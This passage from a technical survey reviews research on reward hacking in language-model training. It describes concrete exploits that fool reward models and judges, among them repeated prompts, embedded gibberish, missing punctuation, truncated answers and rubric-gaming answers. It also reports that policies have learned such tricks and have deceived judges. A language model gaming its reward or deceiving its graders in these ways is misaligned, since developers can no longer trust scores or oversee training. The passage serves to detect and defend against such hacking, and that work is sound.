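A larger judge isn't necessarily safer, as the two Qwen models show. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did. Retraining worked best. The training data combined 160,000 ordinary examples with 20,000 model-written solutions that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten answers, none of which appeared in the new examples. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with human verdicts (a kappa of 0.90).

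Under the exposure measure described earlier, such a weakness matters only if the policy writes answers that exploit it. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues didn't train against one of their judges. Two families of patterns made up at most 4.4% of a policy's answers to hard questions, and at that rate the judge would have granted fewer than 0.17 undeserved rewards per step. However, the collapsed run shows that a policy can sometimes find such answers by itself.

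A developer can run the same test in minutes on a judge that scores cultural appropriateness, using empty answers such as "Every culture has its own customs." But a judge that rejects empty answers may still accept a full, polite paragraph that recommends the wrong thing.

### Training a model to find weak spots

A fixed list contains only tricks that someone has thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. It needs two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂, and earns

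R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, λ is usually greater than 1, and C is chosen so that falling short of T always earns less. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 2 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 8.

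The team attacked three leading reward models of the time, and human judges agreed that 79% to 100% of the sampled attacks were worse than the answers they were paired with. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Model judges were less dependable than human ones. For one target, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but a Llama model with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%, possibly because the attacks also worked on it.

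To repair a reward model, the team added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an attack marked as worse. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. But in the experiments with a simulated human, their best score was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that scores fell later and by less, which is less useful to a developer who can already tell when to stop training. The procedure took about three times the computation of standard training.

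*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) later supported the basic finding. Policies trained with its hardened reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further. *HARVE* (2026) avoids retraining. It compares a small set of good and hacked answers to find the internal features associated with hacking, then edits the reward model's final layer to make it respond less to them. Its benchmark has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking, and tests on eight reward models revealed severe failures on particular kinds.

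Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker misses errors that the reward models share. If both models assign a score of 2 to the advice to open the German farewell gift in private, the attacker's reward for that advice is 2 − 2 · 2 = −2, so training steers it toward other responses.

### Rubrics for questions without an answer

A rubric written by a language model may reward a false answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this with 169 tasks, each pairing a few documents with a question the documents can't settle. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that they support no such figure. But one criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100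 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for the tasks. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A smaller Claude model graded that answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacker's answer against a certificate, a list of claims that the documents do and don't permit. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacker's answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

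This happened on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model that wrote the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks it happened on 36% to 98%, compared with none when the rubric followed the certificate. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, but attacks still exploited 22% to 49% of their rubrics on the difficult tasks. Across repeated attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both exploitable and non-exploitable rubrics for 27 of the 45 tasks, so a developer has to test the exact rubric that training will use rather than rely on the record of the model that wrote it.

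The measured exploitation rate depends heavily on which model checks the attacks. On the same 45 rubrics, with the same attacks and grades, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, but this agreement doesn't prove those flags correct, because all three used the same certificates, and an audit found that some of the prepared honest answers left out things the certificates required. The benchmark also includes 48 answerable tasks, because a rubric that rewarded every refusal would otherwise look robust.

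Some cultural questions are impossible in a similar sense. If Germans disagree about when to open a farewell gift, a rubric that requires a single custom scores a confident stereotype higher than an honest description of the disagreement.

### Repairing a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks to improve the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model drafts from the question alone. If all criteria have equal weight, the reward s is the share of them that an answer meets. The method then runs in rounds of two steps each.

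1. An attacker writes an answer y with a deliberate defect. The attack succeeds if s(y) = 1 under the current rubric and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect seriously harms the answer.
2. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands if s(y) < 1 under the new version and a reviewer finds that it detects the defect and leaves the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision. A memory of past attacks and repairs helps prevent a new repair from undoing an old one. In the paper's simplest example, the draft rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repaired rubric checks that claim too.

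For the farewell gift, a draft might require "polite advice on receiving the gift". An attacker could recommend opening it at home, and the repair would require opening it in front of the group. This works only if the quality judge has the German custom right. If it judges that Germans wait to open gifts, it will find no defect in the attack and might even approve a repair that writes the mistake into the rubric. The same language model plays every role except the grader, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

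The team measured rubric quality on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers (71.7%), and when it wrote answers without deliberate defects (72.8%).

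The team then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user questions. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. They also did best on average on HealthBench Hard, whose physician-written criteria weren't used in training. The 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 28.9% before training to 32.2%, compared with 30.8% for the next best method. The team calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would plot the training reward against a reference score. Yang and colleagues cite *ImpossibleRubrics* but didn't evaluate their rubrics on it, which would be an obvious next experiment.

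### Using the policy to decide when to stop

Testing a reward before training can't find every problem, so the developer also has to monitor the training run. Checking every saved version of the model with a panel of strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which is computed from only the policy and the rubric.

The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

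gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is the answers' average log-probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it. It is normally negative because the answers were written with the rubric in view, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer that way without seeing the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. With a gap of −0.06, the figure is about 94%.

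In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that mostly rise together will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With a weak judge and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so stopping at the gap's peak gave better versions, but the difference was small.

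The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the two runs with a weak judge, where the panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers didn't explain the pattern either, but the team trained each configuration only once.

A more basic limitation is that the gap compares the policy with the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. For a cultural reward, the developer could put the written norm in the instructions in place of the rubric. If that norm were wrong, the gap would still close as the policy learned the mistake.

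### Finding the onset in training logs

A second approach is to examine the answers the policy writes during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent sees each training step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the trick, measures how often the trick appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began.

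The table compares its estimates with the onsets given earlier and shows the range across thresholds in brackets. A simpler monitor used three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
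| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | no alert |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | no alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | no alert |

The agent caught all six. Four of its estimates of when hacking began fell within the reference range, and the other two were 5 or 6 steps early. The simple monitor missed three, and a version that also saw the scores missed the same three. General-purpose coding agents detected hacking in every run but were less reliable at identifying when it began. One based on Claude Haiku placed an onset 302 steps too early. Wang and colleagues' agent cost about five cents per run.

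The agent's false alarm rate is unknown, because Wang and colleagues report no test of it on the two of the eight CHERRL settings that produced no hacking. An agent that reported a trick in every run would also have missed nothing in the six hacked runs. The agent also had complete logs, in which the trick is plain from the late answers, so the results don't establish that it could give a warning during training. Its explanations were less accurate than its dates. In the run with the planted warm tone, for example, it blamed padding with comments about the answer itself. A developer who relied on that diagnosis might fix the wrong part of the reward.

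### A test plan for the farewell gift

The proposed plan below applies these ideas to a reward for accuracy and cultural appropriateness. No published experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers that differ only in the decisive act | The score barely depends on what the answer recommends | The norm behind the labels is wrong |
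| Swapped country names | One custom applies everywhere, or naming the country earns points | The reward has learned a false custom for one country |
| Wrong but gracious answers against right but blunt ones | Manners outweigh the advice | The policy finds a trick that no test answer contains |
| Accuracy and appropriateness reported separately for each culture | An average hides a loss | The scores themselves are wrong |
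| Judges from outside the training judge's family | The policy exploits a mistake peculiar to the training judge | All the judges share the mistake |
| Blind ratings by people from the culture | The norm is wrong, or the answer stereotypes or patronizes | The firm's gift rule is wrong, or the raters don't represent a subgroup |

The first three tests need no trained policy. In the paired test, one answer advises opening the gift "now, in front of everyone" and the other "later, at home", and every other word is the same. This is stricter than CRISP's triplets, which matched tone and length but not wording. If the right answer scores higher in 90 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The developer should also rephrase the right answer, as in CARB's edits, and check that the score changes less than it does when the advised act changes.

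The swap changes the country in the question from Germany to one where people normally open gifts later, and the reward should then rank the two answers in the opposite order. A second version adds "In Germany" to the wrong answer, which shouldn't raise its score.

The third test varies the act and the manner together. Suppose the reward gives these scores:

| | Gracious | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Open it in front of everyone | 0.9 | 0.6 |
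| Open it later, at home | 0.7 | 0.3 |

This reward passes the paired test because the right answer scores higher than the wrong one when both have the same manner. But the gracious wrong answer scores higher than the blunt right one. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the gracious wrong answer would get an advantage of +0.35 and the blunt right answer −0.12. The developer should repeat the test with the complete composite reward, because the rule for combining the scores can correct this ranking or make it worse.

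During training, reports that score accuracy and appropriateness separately should also include the share of answers that are both. If 80% of answers are accurate and 80% are appropriate, anywhere from 60% to 80% can be both. Reporting by culture can cause false alarms. If each of 19 cultures has a 5% chance of showing a spurious drop, at least one will do so in about 62% of checks, assuming the errors are independent. Anyone who sees a drop should therefore check again with new prompts before stopping the run.

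The outside judges should come from developers that supplied neither the training judge nor the model that wrote the rubric. Each should grade some answers with the rubric and some without, since judges without the rubric can notice what it leaves out. Each judge's results should be reported separately, because an average would hide differences as large as those in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because policies have learned to deceive judges that were not used to train them.

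For the blind ratings, Germans would compare answers from the starting model and several saved versions, shown in random order and without scores. They also wouldn't see the written norm, which CRISP's annotators did. Raters should be able to say that both answers are acceptable, and the report should give the full split of opinion. About 200 comparisons between two versions give a margin of error of seven percentage points. The raters can't be expected to know the firm's gift rule, so it needs its own answer key.

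The developer should set the stopping rule before training. For example, training could stop if the training reward rises while the outside judges' scores fall at two checks in a row. Trying the rule on a few runs without known hacking would show how often it stops a run unnecessarily.
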